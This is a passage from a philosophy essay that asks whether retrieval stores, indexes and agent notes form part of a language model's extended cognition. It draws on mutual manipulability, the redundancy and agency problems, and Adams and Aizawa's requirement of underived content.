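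Smart and colleagues intervened more bluntly by switching the search off. The edit provides better evidence because it changes the answer in a particular way instead of just removing it. Cutting the power also stops the answers, and heavy use makes the computers draw more current, so the system and its power supply affect each other. Kaplan faces a similar difficulty with the heart and lungs. Stopping them stops a person from recognising objects, but stimulating them does not change what the person recognises. According to Krickel's *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, Kaplan and two co-authors later proposed separating parts from background conditions by how specific their effects are. By that test the power supply is a background condition, because no adjustment to it would make Digital Andy call Lolo a tortoise.

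For the top-down experiment, the engineer leaves the store alone and asks a different question, such as whether AI systems could have extended minds. Digital Andy's software includes a "tracer" that lists the passages each search returns. The new question changes which paragraphs are listed but not their content.

This fixed store therefore passes if the top-down experiment requires a change in the store's activity, but fails if it requires a change in the store's contents. In the formula from Lewis and colleagues, editing a passage changes p(y | x, z), the model's probability for an answer given that passage. Changing the question changes p(z | x), the passage's score for fit, but it cannot change which passages the store contains.

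Craver's wording favours the activity reading, because φ stands for something a part does. The neurons in the touch experiments passed because their firing changed, even though they remained the same neurons. The contents reading also seems to exclude too much. It would rule out a model's weights, which a new question does not change either, and few people would call the weights mere background to the model's answers.

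The activity reading has its own difficulty, because "the store" can mean the search software or the stored text. The software compares embeddings and returns results, and this activity clearly varies with the question. The software reads some parts of the text and not others, but nothing else happens to the text. If being read counts as a change in the text's activity, then being gripped should count as a change in the wall's activity, and Kaplan would lose the reason for excluding the wall. Yet the text itself has to pass the test if Otto's belief is in his notebook.

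Under the activity reading, the public web would also count as part of the cognition of any system that searches it, because editing a web page can change an answer and a new question changes which pages the search returns. Gillett et al. (2022) give the danger of cognitive bloat as a reason for wanting a way to tell real components from background conditions. On this reading, Kaplan's test does little to prevent such bloat.

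An agent's notes pass the test on both readings if the agent rewrites them. Suppose an agent records a total of 4,100 from a spreadsheet and later reads the note to fill in a form. If someone changes the note to 1,400 before the agent reads it, the agent will probably enter the wrong total. If the agent receives a different task, it will write different notes as well as look up different ones. The notes resemble the swirls that the tuna makes and then uses.

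Some stores fall between a fixed corpus and an agent's notes. For example, help desk staff might add an article whenever their system fails to answer a customer. Customers' questions then change the store, but over weeks and through other people's work. Kaplan leaves the relevant timescale to the science concerned, and a help desk has no established timescale.

### Prompts, arms and other easy passes

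A user's prompt affects the answer at least as much as any stored passage does, and the answer affects the next prompt, since people respond to what they have just read. If ψ is a whole conversation, the user's messages pass the test, and so do the user's finger movements on the keyboard.

Krickel raises the same problem for an experiment that Kaplan uses to support extended cognition. Dana Ballard and colleagues (1995) asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. For most blocks, participants looked at the pattern once before picking up a block of the right colour and again before placing it, rather than memorising colour and position together. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements can count as part of the mechanism behind the task, not just a background condition.

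Krickel points out that arm movements also pass the test. Restraining someone's arms disrupts the copying, and copying a different pattern requires different movements. Arms are part of how people move blocks, but nobody takes this to show that memory extends into the arms.

Krickel proposes two repairs. The first divides ψ into phases and requires that an earlier phase affect the part and that the part then affect a later phase. This excludes a conversation's opening prompt, because no earlier phase produced it, but still allows follow-up prompts. The second requires that the part be involved however experimenters test the ability. Arm movements are excluded because participants could say where each block should go instead of moving it. Whether eye movements are also excluded is an open question, which researchers could investigate by asking blindfolded people to copy a pattern by touch.

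Krickel does not discuss retrieval, but the repairs give reasonable results when applied to it. They exclude finger movements, because a user can speak to Digital Andy instead of typing, and follow-up prompts, because an experimenter could supply every question at the start. They do not exclude the search, because in this system the software fetches passages however the user asks. The result still depends on the ability under test. If someone asks for the capital of France, the search runs, but the model can probably answer from its weights whatever the passages contain. Krickel accepts that the same thing can be a cognitive part relative to one ability and not relative to another.

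### Influence in both directions

Krickel argues that Kaplan commits the coupling-constitution fallacy after all, because Kaplan leaves out Craver's requirement that the part lie within the whole. In Krickel's example, being tired makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other. Two agents that exchange messages present the same problem. Changing what either agent writes changes what the other does, but this does not make either one part of the other.

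*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a 2026 proposal for experiments on people who work with AI, in effect concedes the point. It describes mutual manipulability as evidence of two-way causal coupling, and therefore adds a second requirement, a high degree of integration between person and system, measured on eight dimensions. Its top-down experiment changes the person's goals or prompts and records the effect on the model's output, a test that a pocket calculator would also pass. The proposal reports no results yet.

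Other philosophers reply that two-way influence of the right kind is constitution. Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, argues that the fallacy, cognitive bloat and the confusion over how the embedded and extended views differ all stem from the lack of a principled criterion of constitution. Palermos takes up an earlier suggestion that non-linear relations could supply the criterion. Two things contribute non-linearly when their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Feedback loops often work this way, because each side's output becomes the other's input and nobody can divide the result into separate contributions.

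Non-linearity alone would be too weak a criterion for retrieval systems. Lewis and colleagues' formula multiplies the passage's score by the model's probability, so their joint effect is not a sum even when the system reads the store only once. If the criterion requires a feedback loop, a store that the system reads once per question is presumably still an aid, because nothing feeds back into it. An agent that uses the results of one search to word the next forms a loop with the search software, but the stored text doesn't change. When the agent also rewrites its notes, the loop includes the text, so such notes are the strongest candidate for being part of its cognition.

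The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff reaches a similar position by rethinking constitution. His *Extended cognition and the causal-constitutive fallacy* criticizes standard accounts for treating constitution as a relation that holds at a single moment, as between a statue and its bronze. Such a relation suits objects better than processes, which take time. In *Diachronic Constitution*, Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein deny that causation and constitution are always distinct. They argue that constitution over time arises from continuous reciprocal causation, in which things keep affecting one another. Kirchhoff's *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* treats mutual manipulability as an instance of such causation.

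A single lookup involves no continuing exchange, so Kirchhoff's argument gives no reason to count a store that the system reads once as part of its cognition. The argument gives some support for counting a store that an agent reads and rewrites at every step, if a series of separate steps is close enough to continuous. But Kirchhoff claims only that causes can be constituents "in the right circumstances". Sleep and tiredness also affect each other repeatedly, so the account needs a further condition to avoid counting one as part of the other.

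### Whether anyone can intervene on the whole

The top-down experiment is supposed to change the behaviour of the whole and thereby affect the part. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that no experiment can do this. A whole cannot behave differently unless at least one of its parts changes, so whatever alters the whole must also act on the parts. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched because certain cells release potassium and lose pressure. Nobody can make the leaves fold first and then see what the folding does to the cells. An intervention that affects the whole and its parts along separate routes is called "fat-handed".

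In a retrieval system, the software uses a new question to search the database before the language model begins to reply. The engineer who changed the question therefore gave the store a different input, rather than changing "the answering" and seeing an effect on the store.

Taken strictly, the argument implies that nothing passes Craver's test, not even the neurons in the touch experiments. James Woodward, whose theory of causation Craver uses, later relaxed the definition of an intervention to allow for this kind of case. But a new question that acts on the store and the answer by separate routes would change both even if neither were part of the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add the condition that every way of changing the whole must also change at least one of the proposed parts. If the whole and its parts were only separate effects of the same causes, someone should eventually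 find a way to change the whole alone. If nobody does, constitution is the best explanation, though no finite number of experiments can prove it. Craver and two co-authors concede some problems with the original account in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021).

Baumgartner and Wilutzky show that the relaxed test cannot decide between the extended and embedded views, because an experimenter must already know which things belong to the whole in order to apply it. In the Lolo experiment, defenders of both views expect the system to call Lolo a tortoise. A defender of the extended view will say that the edit altered a part of the answering process, while a defender of the embedded view will say that it altered a cause of that process, since the new text reached the model through the context window.

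Timing also doesn't settle whether the search is a cause of ψ or part of it. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest that a cause can change before its effect does, while a part changes during the same period as the whole. In Digital Andy, the search ends before the model writes its first word, so it is an earlier cause if ψ is only the writing of the reply, but falls within ψ if ψ runs from the question to the reply.

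Krickel replies that a thing can lie within a process without being a constituent of it. A mouse may digest food while it swims through a maze, but digestion does not help it find the way out. A critic should therefore grant that the search lies within the process and then check whether it passes the rest of the test. This is a fair answer to the charge that the test assumes the extended view, but someone still has to choose where the process begins and ends, and measurement can't settle it. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that the choice rests on practical considerations, which conflict. Constitution explains why the whole and its parts always change together, but a purely causal account is simpler.

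They do accept that experiments can refute a specific claim of constitution. If editing a passage makes no difference to the answers across a wide range of questions, that is good evidence that the passage plays no part in how the system answers them, whichever view of minds is right. The test can also show whether a system changes its store as it works, and so whether the comparison with Otto's rewritten notebook is fair. When the tracer shows that the search returned a passage, editing that passage can reveal whether the model relied on it or would have given the same answer from its weights.

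## Whether the model uses its store, and what makes the call

Smart and colleagues had to ask how much Digital Andy relied on its store and how much on its weights. They compare the system with Otto, since both draw on a record outside a neural network, but conclude that it does not qualify as an extended system. Their conclusion is notable because they, including Clark, are sympathetic to the extended view.

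### What Digital Andy could answer without its store

The researchers wrote 20 questions about Clark's work and put each to the same GPT-3.5 model in four conditions. In three of them, the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, told the model to impersonate Clark. Two of these three had the search on, one fetching paragraphs and the other longer sections, and the third had it off. In the fourth condition the search was also off, and the system prompt told the model only that it was a helpful assistant.

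With the search off and the plain instruction, the model did not recognise "wideware", Clark's word for outside resources that play an integral part in thinking, and it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With the search on, it answered both questions correctly. To the researchers' surprise, it also answered both correctly with the search off when the system prompt told it to impersonate Clark. The weights evidently held a good deal about Clark's work that the plain instruction had failed to bring out.

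The new instruction did not recover everything. The model still did not know about Lolo the cat, and it gave a poor answer about the Dark Room Problem, an objection to the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input and reducing their errors. According to this objection, if the theory were true, people should want to sit in a dark room where nothing surprises them. The model's reply included the connection with this theory, which Clark has written about at length, only when the search was on.

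The researchers describe their evaluation as informal. They took one reply per question from a single run in December 2023, so some differences between conditions could be chance. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the results don't show how much a current model would gain from the same store. But the finding that raises the philosophical problem doesn't depend on careful scoring, because a model that can explain wideware with its search switched off must have the information somewhere in its weights.

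### The redundancy problem

Otto needs his notebook because his brain no longer holds the museum's address, or at least he can't recall it. If a model's weights already contain the information in its store, the comparison with Otto is weaker, and it is unclear what the store adds. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem.

They test it with a change to the original thought experiment. Suppose Inga, whose memory is good, also carries a notebook and looks up the museum's address in it. She could have remembered the address, but this time her notebook guides her just as Otto's guides him. Smart and colleagues see no reason to call Otto's use of the notebook extended but not Inga's. They make the same point about multiplying 777 by 999 on paper, which defenders of the extended view commonly count as extended thinking. Some people could do the calculation in their heads, but that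 doesn't change what happens when they use paper. The researchers also asked Digital Andy about Inga's case, and its answer matched their view, though they admit that a system drawing on the existing literature could hardly shed new light on it.

This is a good argument about individual acts of looking something up, but it is less convincing about belief. Inga already believes from memory that the museum is on 53rd Street. We can explain her belief without mentioning her notebook, whereas the claim about Otto was that his belief was in the notebook. A store that duplicates information in the weights might therefore be part of an extended process without adding anything to what the system believes.

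Overlap matters more if it leads the model to ignore the store. If Inga reads the address in her notebook but relies on her memory, her belief does not depend on the notebook. Smart and colleagues accept that the same would be true of a model that ignored the passages it received.

They give three reasons to think that Digital Andy does not ignore the retrieved information. The first is that the prompt includes an instruction to use it, but they concede that this shows little, since the model might not follow the instruction. The second is that some replies mention "retrieved information" despite an instruction not to. This is also weak evidence, because the phrase appears in the prompt and the model could be repeating it. The third, the difference in the answers about the Dark Room Problem, is better evidence, but it comes from one reply in each condition.

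A false passage, like the one that called Lolo a tortoise, would be a clearer test, because the model would not get the same answer from its weights.

### Planted answers

Lai and Huang (2026) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *FutureBench*. They asked several models questions about news events, first without any passage and then with one that supported a false answer. Another model had written the passages in the style of news reports. The researchers put each passage directly into the prompt, so the experiment tests how models use a passage, not whether a search would find it.

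One of the models, GPT-5.1, correctly answered 1,422 of 1,825 questions about events from 2020 to early 2024 without a passage. The table shows how often it gave the planted answer under three different instructions.

| Instruction to GPT-5.1 | Planted answer given, questions it could answer unaided | Planted answer given, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Use the passage and your own knowledge; if they conflict, give the answer you believe | 33% | 76% |
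| Check the passage, then treat it as the main basis for the answer | 70% | 90% |
| The passage may be misleading; your own knowledge takes precedence | 13% | 54% |

Under every instruction, passages had less influence when the model could already answer from its weights. The redundancy problem is therefore real but a matter of degree, and Smart and colleagues were right to suspect that the influence of retrieved text varies from question to question. It also varies with the prompt. On the questions that GPT-5.1 could answer unaided, the share of planted answers ranged from 13% to 70% when only the wording of the prompt changed. How far a store guides a model's answers thus depends partly on instructions that engineers can quickly change.

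A model that answers correctly despite a false passage may have processed the passage and rejected it, as a person might disbelieve a note, rather than ignored it. Otto, however, automatically endorses what he reads in his notebook. When instructed to put its own knowledge first, GPT-5.1 treats a passage more like a claim from a source that may be unreliable than like an entry in Otto's notebook.

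### An index that the model bypassed

Mainen's paper *The Library Theorem* explicitly makes use of the store a condition of cognitive extension. Its main argument concerns how efficiently a model can find things in a store. Suppose a store has N pages in random order. On average, a model must read (N + 1)/2 of them to find a particular item. Now suppose the store has an index arranged as a tree, in which each index page points to b further pages. The model then needs at most

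⌈log_b N⌉ + 1

page reads, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 pages and b = 10, that is 4 reads instead of about 500. Mainen's reason for calling the model with its index a different cognitive system is that the structure of the store partly constitutes its capacity to reason. Mainen also appeals to the parity principle, on the ground that the file system does the same job as a larger context window would.

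The experiments support the claim about efficiency. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini had to find the value for a given key in a store with ten items per page. When the store held 500 random strings, the agent read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with it. Mainen then shuffled the index so that its entries pointed to the wrong pages, and accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, which shows that the agent was relying on the index.

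The embedded view also predicts these results, as well as the effect of slowing down Khan and Lipizzi's store. The comparison with a larger context window does not settle whether the store is part of the model's cognition either, because a critic need not accept that the context window is part of a mind.

The part of the experiment in which Mainen varied the store's content bears more directly on the redundancy problem. Besides random strings, Mainen used numbered entries such as "Item 247: 247" and one-sentence encyclopedia facts about topics the model had almost certainly met in training. In some runs the agent had a plain index, which listed every page. In others it had a two-level index, where it had to choose a section and then a page. The table gives the share of correct answers, with 30 runs for each figure.

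| Items in store | Encyclopedia facts, plain index | Encyclopedia facts, two-level index | Numbered entries, two-level index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| 500 | 90% | 43% | 100% |

With 200 encyclopedia facts and a two-level index, 22 of the 30 runs used up their 100,000 tokens (small pieces of text), and most runs never opened a page of facts. Mainen attributes this to the model producing answers from its weights instead of following the steps for looking them up.

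Mainen attributes the failure to the familiarity of the content, not to the structure of the index. But the agent did well on the same facts with the plain index, so familiar content was not enough to cause the failure, which seems to have also required a longer procedure. The results are also clearer evidence that the agent failed to use the store than that it relied on its weights instead. An agent relying on its weights could have submitted an answer at once, but most of these runs looped until the allowance ran out. Mainen repeated part of the study with the stronger GPT-5.4, but only with random strings, so it remains open whether that model would bypass the store when the content is familiar.

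The numbered entries are a real counterpart to Inga with her notebook. The model could easily have guessed that the value of item 247 was 247, but in every run the agent read exactly one page and answered correctly. This supports Smart and colleagues' claim that overlap is harmless as long as the system still uses the store.

Mainen similarly holds that a model which ignores its index because it "already knows" the answer is a closed system, not an extended one. Khan and Lipizzi identify the condition that a model use its index with Clark and Chalmers' requirement that Otto automatically endorse his notebook. This condition has the odd result that the same model and index could form an extended system for random strings but not for encyclopedia facts. A defender of the extended view can accept this, since an entry in Otto's notebook is one of his beliefs only if he would consult it and act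 on it. But then one would have to check which of a store's contents the system would use before counting the whole store as part of its memory.

The redundancy problem differs from the coupling-constitution objection because it concerns whether the store affects the model's answers at all, which is a question about coupling. Adams and Aizawa grant the coupling but deny that it is enough to make a resource part of cognition. An engineer who showed that every answer depended on the store would solve the redundancy problem but would not answer their objection.

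### The agency problem

Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the app around the language model starts every search, so the model does nothing comparable. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem.

They consider a variation in which George looks things up for Otto. If George responds to Otto's requests, or watches Otto and anticipates what he needs to know, they think Otto might still count as the one whose mind is extended. They find it harder to say this of the model in Digital Andy, because the app calls the model rather than the reverse, and every process in the system begins and ends with the app. They ask why the app and its database should be parts of the model's extended cognition when the model could just as well be part of the app's.

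On these grounds they conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they admit the matter is not clear-cut. They say in a footnote that they disagree among themselves about how much the agency problem matters, and that the paper gives the views of the lead author, Paul Smart. The conclusion therefore cannot be confidently attributed to Clark.

Part of the difficulty comes from comparing Otto with the bare model. Smart and colleagues first use "Digital Andy" for the model together with the retrieved information, but when they discuss agency they use it for the model alone. Otto is a whole person, and his brain needs his hands to open a notebook. If his counterpart is the model and the app together, the search does start inside the system whose mind is in question. A defender who takes this route needs some reason to treat the model and the app as a single thinker, and exchanging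 text is a weak reason.

The requirement that the thinker start the search could also be too strict. A smell can bring back a childhood memory that the person wasn't trying to recall, and the memory is still theirs. The process seems to need only to start somewhere within the person, whether or not they decide to start it. The app's search would fail even this weaker requirement if the thinker is the bare model.

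The store might instead be part of the user's cognition, a possibility Smart and colleagues do not pursue. In their view, the clearest cases of extension are those where an individual triggers a process that then affects that individual. In Digital Andy, the user asks the question and reads the answer, so by this standard the store is more plausibly part of the user's cognition than the model's. Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, suggests a similar connection when he relates extended cognition to the work of a researcher who directs several language models and checks their output.

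The agency problem is also separate from the coupling-constitution objection, since someone could accept that the store is part of an extended process and still ask whose process it is. But it challenges one of Clark's replies to Adams and Aizawa, that coupling determines which system a part belongs to. In Digital Andy, the app, the model, the database and the user are all coupled, so coupling alone doesn't identify the model as the one that the store extends.

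### Models that start their own searches

Smart and colleagues think that some retrieval systems avoid both problems. In what they call active RAG, the model can answer from its weights or start a search when its weights would not produce a good answer. Their example is the system described in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which has two versions that differ in what starts the search.

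In the main version, the model drafts its next sentence without retrieved documents. Software then checks the probability the model assigned to each token. If any probability falls below a threshold θ, the software uses the draft to search for documents, and the model writes the sentence again with those documents in its context window. The system never searches if θ is 0 and searches for every sentence if θ is 1. In the other version, the prompt contains examples of how to write a search command. When the model writes one, the software stops the model, runs the search and adds the results to the prompt.

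These versions match the two ways George could help Otto. In the main version, the software is like a George who watches Otto and fetches the notebook when Otto looks unsure. The engineers decide how unsure he must look by setting θ, and the model does not request the search. In the version with search commands, the software is like a George who waits for Otto to ask. That version answers the agency problem more directly, but Jiang and colleagues preferred the main version because they found that the model's own search queries could be unreliable. In many current systems the model requests searches, so the agency problem now applies mainly to simpler designs like Digital Andy.

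It is more doubtful that such systems also escape the redundancy problem. Smart and colleagues say they do, because the model searches only when it predicts that its weights can't supply everything it needs. Models that start their own searches are often less selective. *AdaSearch* (2025) examined Search-R1, a model that learned to search by being rewarded for correct final answers, and found that it searched for every question, including those it could have answered from its weights.

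Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models a search tool and both answerable and unanswerable questions. The tool raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The models should have declined to answer the unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, but the share of responses that did so fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers let one model, o4-mini, make up to 19 searches, its accuracy levelled off after about seven. A model that starts its own searches may therefore keep searching when the store has nothing to add.

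Adams and Aizawa would not count the store as part of a model's cognition even if the model searched only when it needed to. A mathematician who picks up a calculator for a hard sum decides when to use it and relies on the result, but on their view the calculator is still a tool. Which party starts the search helps to establish whose cognition the store would extend, if it extended anyone's.

### Extended computation as a fallback

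Smart and colleagues suggest that doubtful readers speak of extended computation instead of extended cognition. In support, they quote a passage from Clark's 2023 book *The Experience Machine* about differentiable neural computers, which are neural networks that read from and write to a separate data store. Such a network can plan a journey on the London Underground using a stored map of the lines. Clark describes the store as part of an extended computational process.

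The idea has independent support from wide computationalism, which Kersten defends. This is the view that some computations take place partly outside the individual. It starts from the observation that where a computation's steps occur does not affect which computation it is. Adding two numbers is the same computation whether one machine does it or two machines share the work. On this view, the distance between a language model and its database is no reason to deny that they carry out one computation together.

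Changing the vocabulary does not remove the redundancy and agency problems. If the model's output never depended on the retrieved passages, the search would contribute nothing to computing the answer. The agency problem remains because an "extended" process must extend something. When a cash machine checks a customer's balance with a bank, an engineer can describe one computation across both machines or two computations that exchange a message. Neither description requires saying that one machine's computation extends into the other. An engineer can likewise describe Digital Andy as one computation spread over an app, a model and a database, without treating any of them as the centre from which the others extend.

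Anyone who adopts the fallback also gives up the claim that made Otto's case interesting. *What is left of the active externalism debate?* argues that identifying the causal mechanisms behind a capacity does not settle whether the capacity is cognitive. If so, an engineer could trace every step from the user's question through the database to the reply, and show that the steps form a single computation, without learning whether any of it is remembering.

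## The requirement of underived content

We need an account of what makes a process cognitive to decide whether any step in Digital Andy's work is remembering. Adams and Aizawa (2001) offered part of one in *The bounds of cognition*, where they argued that cognition must involve underived content, which the entries in an ordinary notebook lack. A store of documents seems to lack underived content too, no matter how quickly the system can search the store or which part of the system starts the search. It is harder to say whether a language model's weights have underived content, and the strength of the objection to retrieval stores depends on the answer.

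### What the condition requires

The content of a representation is what it represents, for example that the cat is hungry. A thought and a written sentence can share this content but have it for different reasons. The sentence has it because English speakers conventionally use those words that way. Content that depends on convention or interpretation is derived. Nobody agreed that a certain brain state would be the thought that the cat is hungry, so the content of that state is underived.

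Adams and Aizawa hold that "cognitive states must involve intrinsic, non-derived content". The word "involve" allows for thoughts that might include some elements without such content, such as ones that work like brackets or full stops. In a later reply to Clark, they explain that a process that involves no underived content at all is not cognitive.

The condition also doesn't require each piece of a thought to have its own content. It allows for a system whose total state has the content that roses are red, although no part of that state represents roses. This matters for neural networks, where a single fact may depend on many weights together.

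Adams and Aizawa use the condition against both of Clark and Chalmers' examples. The shapes on a Tetris screen are the blocks the player has to fit together, not representations of blocks, so they have no content of any kind. The address in Otto's notebook does have content, but only because of the conventions of written English, whereas Inga's memory of the address has underived content. Adams and Aizawa conclude that Otto's notes are not beliefs or memories.

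Adams and Aizawa present the requirement of underived content as a hypothesis about the processes psychologists study, not as a definition of the word "cognitive", and they combine it with a further requirement about the kind of process involved. They also don't limit underived content to brains. Aizawa (2010) says in *The Boundaries Still Stand* that a notebook could in principle have it, though typical notebooks do not, and that each case needs its own assessment.

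If convention does not give a thought its content, something else must. Philosophers have proposed several theories:

- Jerry Fodor's theory is that a mental symbol means *cat* if cats cause it as a matter of law, and if anything else that causes it, such as a small dog seen at dusk, does so only because cats do.
- Fred Dretske's is that a state means that something is present if its function within the system is to indicate that thing.
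- Ruth Millikan also appeals to functions, and traces them to a history of selection in which states of that kind helped earlier organisms by corresponding to something in the world.
- John Searle holds that content is a causal property that brains, and things like them, have by their nature.

Adams and Aizawa do not endorse any of these theories, and Aizawa mentions that they have criticised Fodor's in print. In their view, there is broad agreement that thoughts have underived content and disagreement only about what gives thoughts that content.

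Adams and Aizawa have defined underived content in two ways that can give different results. In one chapter, they describe it as content that "does not depend on other previously existing content". The philosopher Justin Fisher objected that ordinary memories would fail this test, since a memory of a face gets its content from earlier perceptions of it. Aizawa calls Fisher's examples the most compelling published attack of their kind and answers that "derived" here just means "conventional". Under that definition, the memory's content can still be underived, because the parts of the brain that handle perception do not set up a convention for the parts that handle memory.

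Aizawa illustrates this with a simple computer that represents each number by a row of that many strokes. Someone chose this convention, so the strokes have derived content. When the computer adds a stroke to a row of four, it derives a row that means five, but only by computation, without anyone adopting a new convention. Aizawa concedes that one of Fisher's examples, perceiving one thing as on top of another, needs more work.

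The definition of underived content matters for language models because they learn from text that already has content. If underived content must not depend on earlier content, a model trained on human writing seems to fail automatically, but so does much of human memory. If it only has to be nonconventional, the model might pass.

### Euler circles and a Martian's memory

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark replies with an example of derived content inside the head. Two overlapping Euler circles stand, by convention, for two sets that share members. Yet someone can solve a problem by imagining the circles, and this is surely thinking.

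Adams and Aizawa answer that Clark confuses the circles on paper with the mental image of them. The circles on paper get their meaning from convention, but the image could get its content differently, perhaps in the way Fodor describes. They accept that nobody would have such an image if nobody had invented the diagrams. But nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented cars, and that doesn't make the content of those images conventional.

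The comparison with cars shows how an image can represent a *drawing* of two circles without any convention. It is less helpful in explaining how the image stands for sets. Suppose a teacher announces that overlap will now mean that two sets have no members in common. A student can adopt the new rule at once and reason with the same image, so the image's meaning in this reasoning seems to follow a convention. Adams and Aizawa could reply that the change is in the student's other thoughts about the image, and that those thoughts have underived content.

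Clark anticipates an answer of this kind and points out that it helps Otto's case too, because reading the notebook also sets off brain activity with underived content. He admits that the time before Otto reads it is harder to address. Inga's belief presumably has underived content even while she is asleep, whereas the ink in the notebook does not.

In reply, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words. When a Martian needs a fact, its brain sends the stored picture to the visual areas, and the Martian reads it. Clark thinks we would readily count the stored pictures as part of the Martian's memory, even though the words in them have their meaning by convention. He adds that some people with exceptional memories recall a passage by picturing the page and inspecting it. Clark concludes that, at most, a stored item with derived content must be suitably linked to states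 with underived content, and that the entries in Otto's notebook meet this condition.

A retrieval system closely resembles the Martian, since it stores text, fetches it and passes it to a network for processing. But a critic can accept that the Martian remembers something and still dispute what it remembers. Perhaps it remembers what a page looked like and learns the address by reading the remembered page. Someone who memorises a sentence in a foreign language and translates it a year later has remembered the sentence all year, but learns what it means only when translating it. Clark's case therefore supports the claim that stored text can be part of a memory process more strongly than the claim that it can be a belief about what the text describes.

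Clark's example of the moral agent also supports his more general point that a whole may need a property that its parts lack. Piredda uses this point to argue that the condition cannot exclude extended cognition. Nobody who defends the extended view claims that notebooks alone could make up a thinker. Every extended process they describe includes a brain, so it involves some underived content and satisfies the condition.

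Piredda is right about processes. When Otto looks up the address, the process as a whole includes plenty of underived content, and the condition gives no reason to exclude the notebook from it. The claim that Otto already has a belief in his notebook before he opens it is more vulnerable, because the entry is supposed to be the belief. The allowance for brackets and full stops doesn't help, since the address would be the whole belief rather than a punctuation mark within it. Adams and Aizawa therefore have a better case against stored beliefs than against extended processes. In Digital Andy's case, their objection threatens the claim that the whole system knew about Lolo the cat before anyone asked.

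Piredda also assumes that the system includes a brain. Otto's brain supplies the underived content that the process needs. In a retrieval system, the only comparable source is the model itself, and many people doubt that it has any underived content.

### Challenges to the distinction

Daniel Dennett denies that any content is underived. In his view, people's mental states get their meaning from natural selection, much as a machine's states get theirs from its designers. He also holds that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can predict and explain by attributing beliefs.

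Adams and Aizawa reply to the second idea with an example of two people, Mike and Ike. Suppose Mike's thoughts have content only because Ike interprets him as having them. Ike's interpretation is itself a thought, so it needs content too. If that content depends on a third person's interpretation, the same question arises about the third person, and the series has to end with someone whose thoughts have content without an interpreter. If Ike is instead responding to some real property of Mike, then Mike's thoughts have underived content after all.

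The narrower meaning of "derived" lets defenders of the requirement answer the objection from natural selection. Natural selection may explain why brain states have the content they do, but it does not establish conventions. In Millikan's theory, a history of selection is what makes content underived, so she and Dennett disagree partly about how to use the word "derived".

Dennett could accept the second half of the argument about Mike and Ike and say that there is a real pattern in Mike's behaviour, and that having beliefs consists in having such a pattern. But on this view, nothing confines the pattern to brains. If the best way to predict Digital Andy is to treat the whole system as knowing about Lolo, the whole system would know about Lolo, even though the sentence in the store has its meaning by convention. The requirement of underived content could then not be used to exclude retrieval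 stores.

Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, accepts that people have representations but argues that Adams and Aizawa can't justify requiring underived content, because they have no theory of what makes something a mental representation or how it gets its content. Menary compares their position to genetics without a model of genes. Menary also points out that Searle introduced the distinction between derived and underived content to attack the idea that symbols in a computer could amount to thought, which makes it an odd foundation for the view that thinking is the processing of representations.

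Menary also asks why the source of content should matter if the content is the same. Someone can think that the Harbour Bridge looks beautiful this morning and then say so, and Adams and Aizawa agree that the thought and the utterance have the same content. *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* (2011), a blog post on their side of the dispute, answers that there is still a difference in kind, because the thought and the utterance get their content from different conditions.

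The post describes the difference correctly but does not explain why it should decide what counts as cognitive. Origins sometimes matter for classification. A burn from a lamp is not sunburn, even if it looks exactly like it. But doctors treat both the same way, and a psychologist explaining why Otto walked to 53rd Street may care what the entry means and how it guides him, not how it came to mean that.

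Menary has a more direct counterexample in mathematics. Theories such as Fodor's, Dretske's and Millikan's do not explain how anyone can think that π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. Menary thinks people get such contents from sentences they have learned in a public language. Menary cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who holds that people inherit an approximate sense of quantity and make it exact by learning number words and numerals. If so, mental arithmetic uses conventional symbols, and a rule that only underived content is cognitive would exclude much of what Dehaene studies.

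Adams and Aizawa can give the same answer as for Euler circles, that the symbol in the head gets its content by some nonconventional route. But without a theory of underived content, they can only say that such a route may exist. Aizawa argues that they do not need a theory to deal with Otto, because ordinary notebook entries are standard examples of derived content, and a theory implying that their content is underived would come close to refuting itself.

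That seems fair for clear cases, just as people could tell gold from brass before they had a theory of atoms. But the numbers inside a language model are not a standard example of either kind of content, so anyone who applies the condition to them needs the theory that Menary says is missing.

### What a firm can change by redefining a code

Adams and Aizawa argue that brain states do not have their content by convention. A community could decide that a yellow flag, instead of a white one, will mean surrender, but it could not decide to change what the firing of a certain group of neurons means. This test is easy to apply to the parts of a retrieval system.

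Suppose a firm grades faults in its computer systems from P1, the most urgent, to P4, the least. Its retrieval store holds a glossary of these codes and a manual that contains the sentence "A failed payment server is P1." On Monday the managers agree to reverse the scale, making P1 the least urgent. On Tuesday someone updates the glossary but not the manual.

| Part of the system | After Monday's agreement | After Tuesday's edit |
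|---|---|---|
| The sentence in the manual | New meaning, same characters | No further change |
| The embedding of that sentence | Same numbers | Same numbers |
| The model's activity when it reads the sentence | No change | Changes if the search also fetches the new glossary entry |
| The model's weights | No change | No change |

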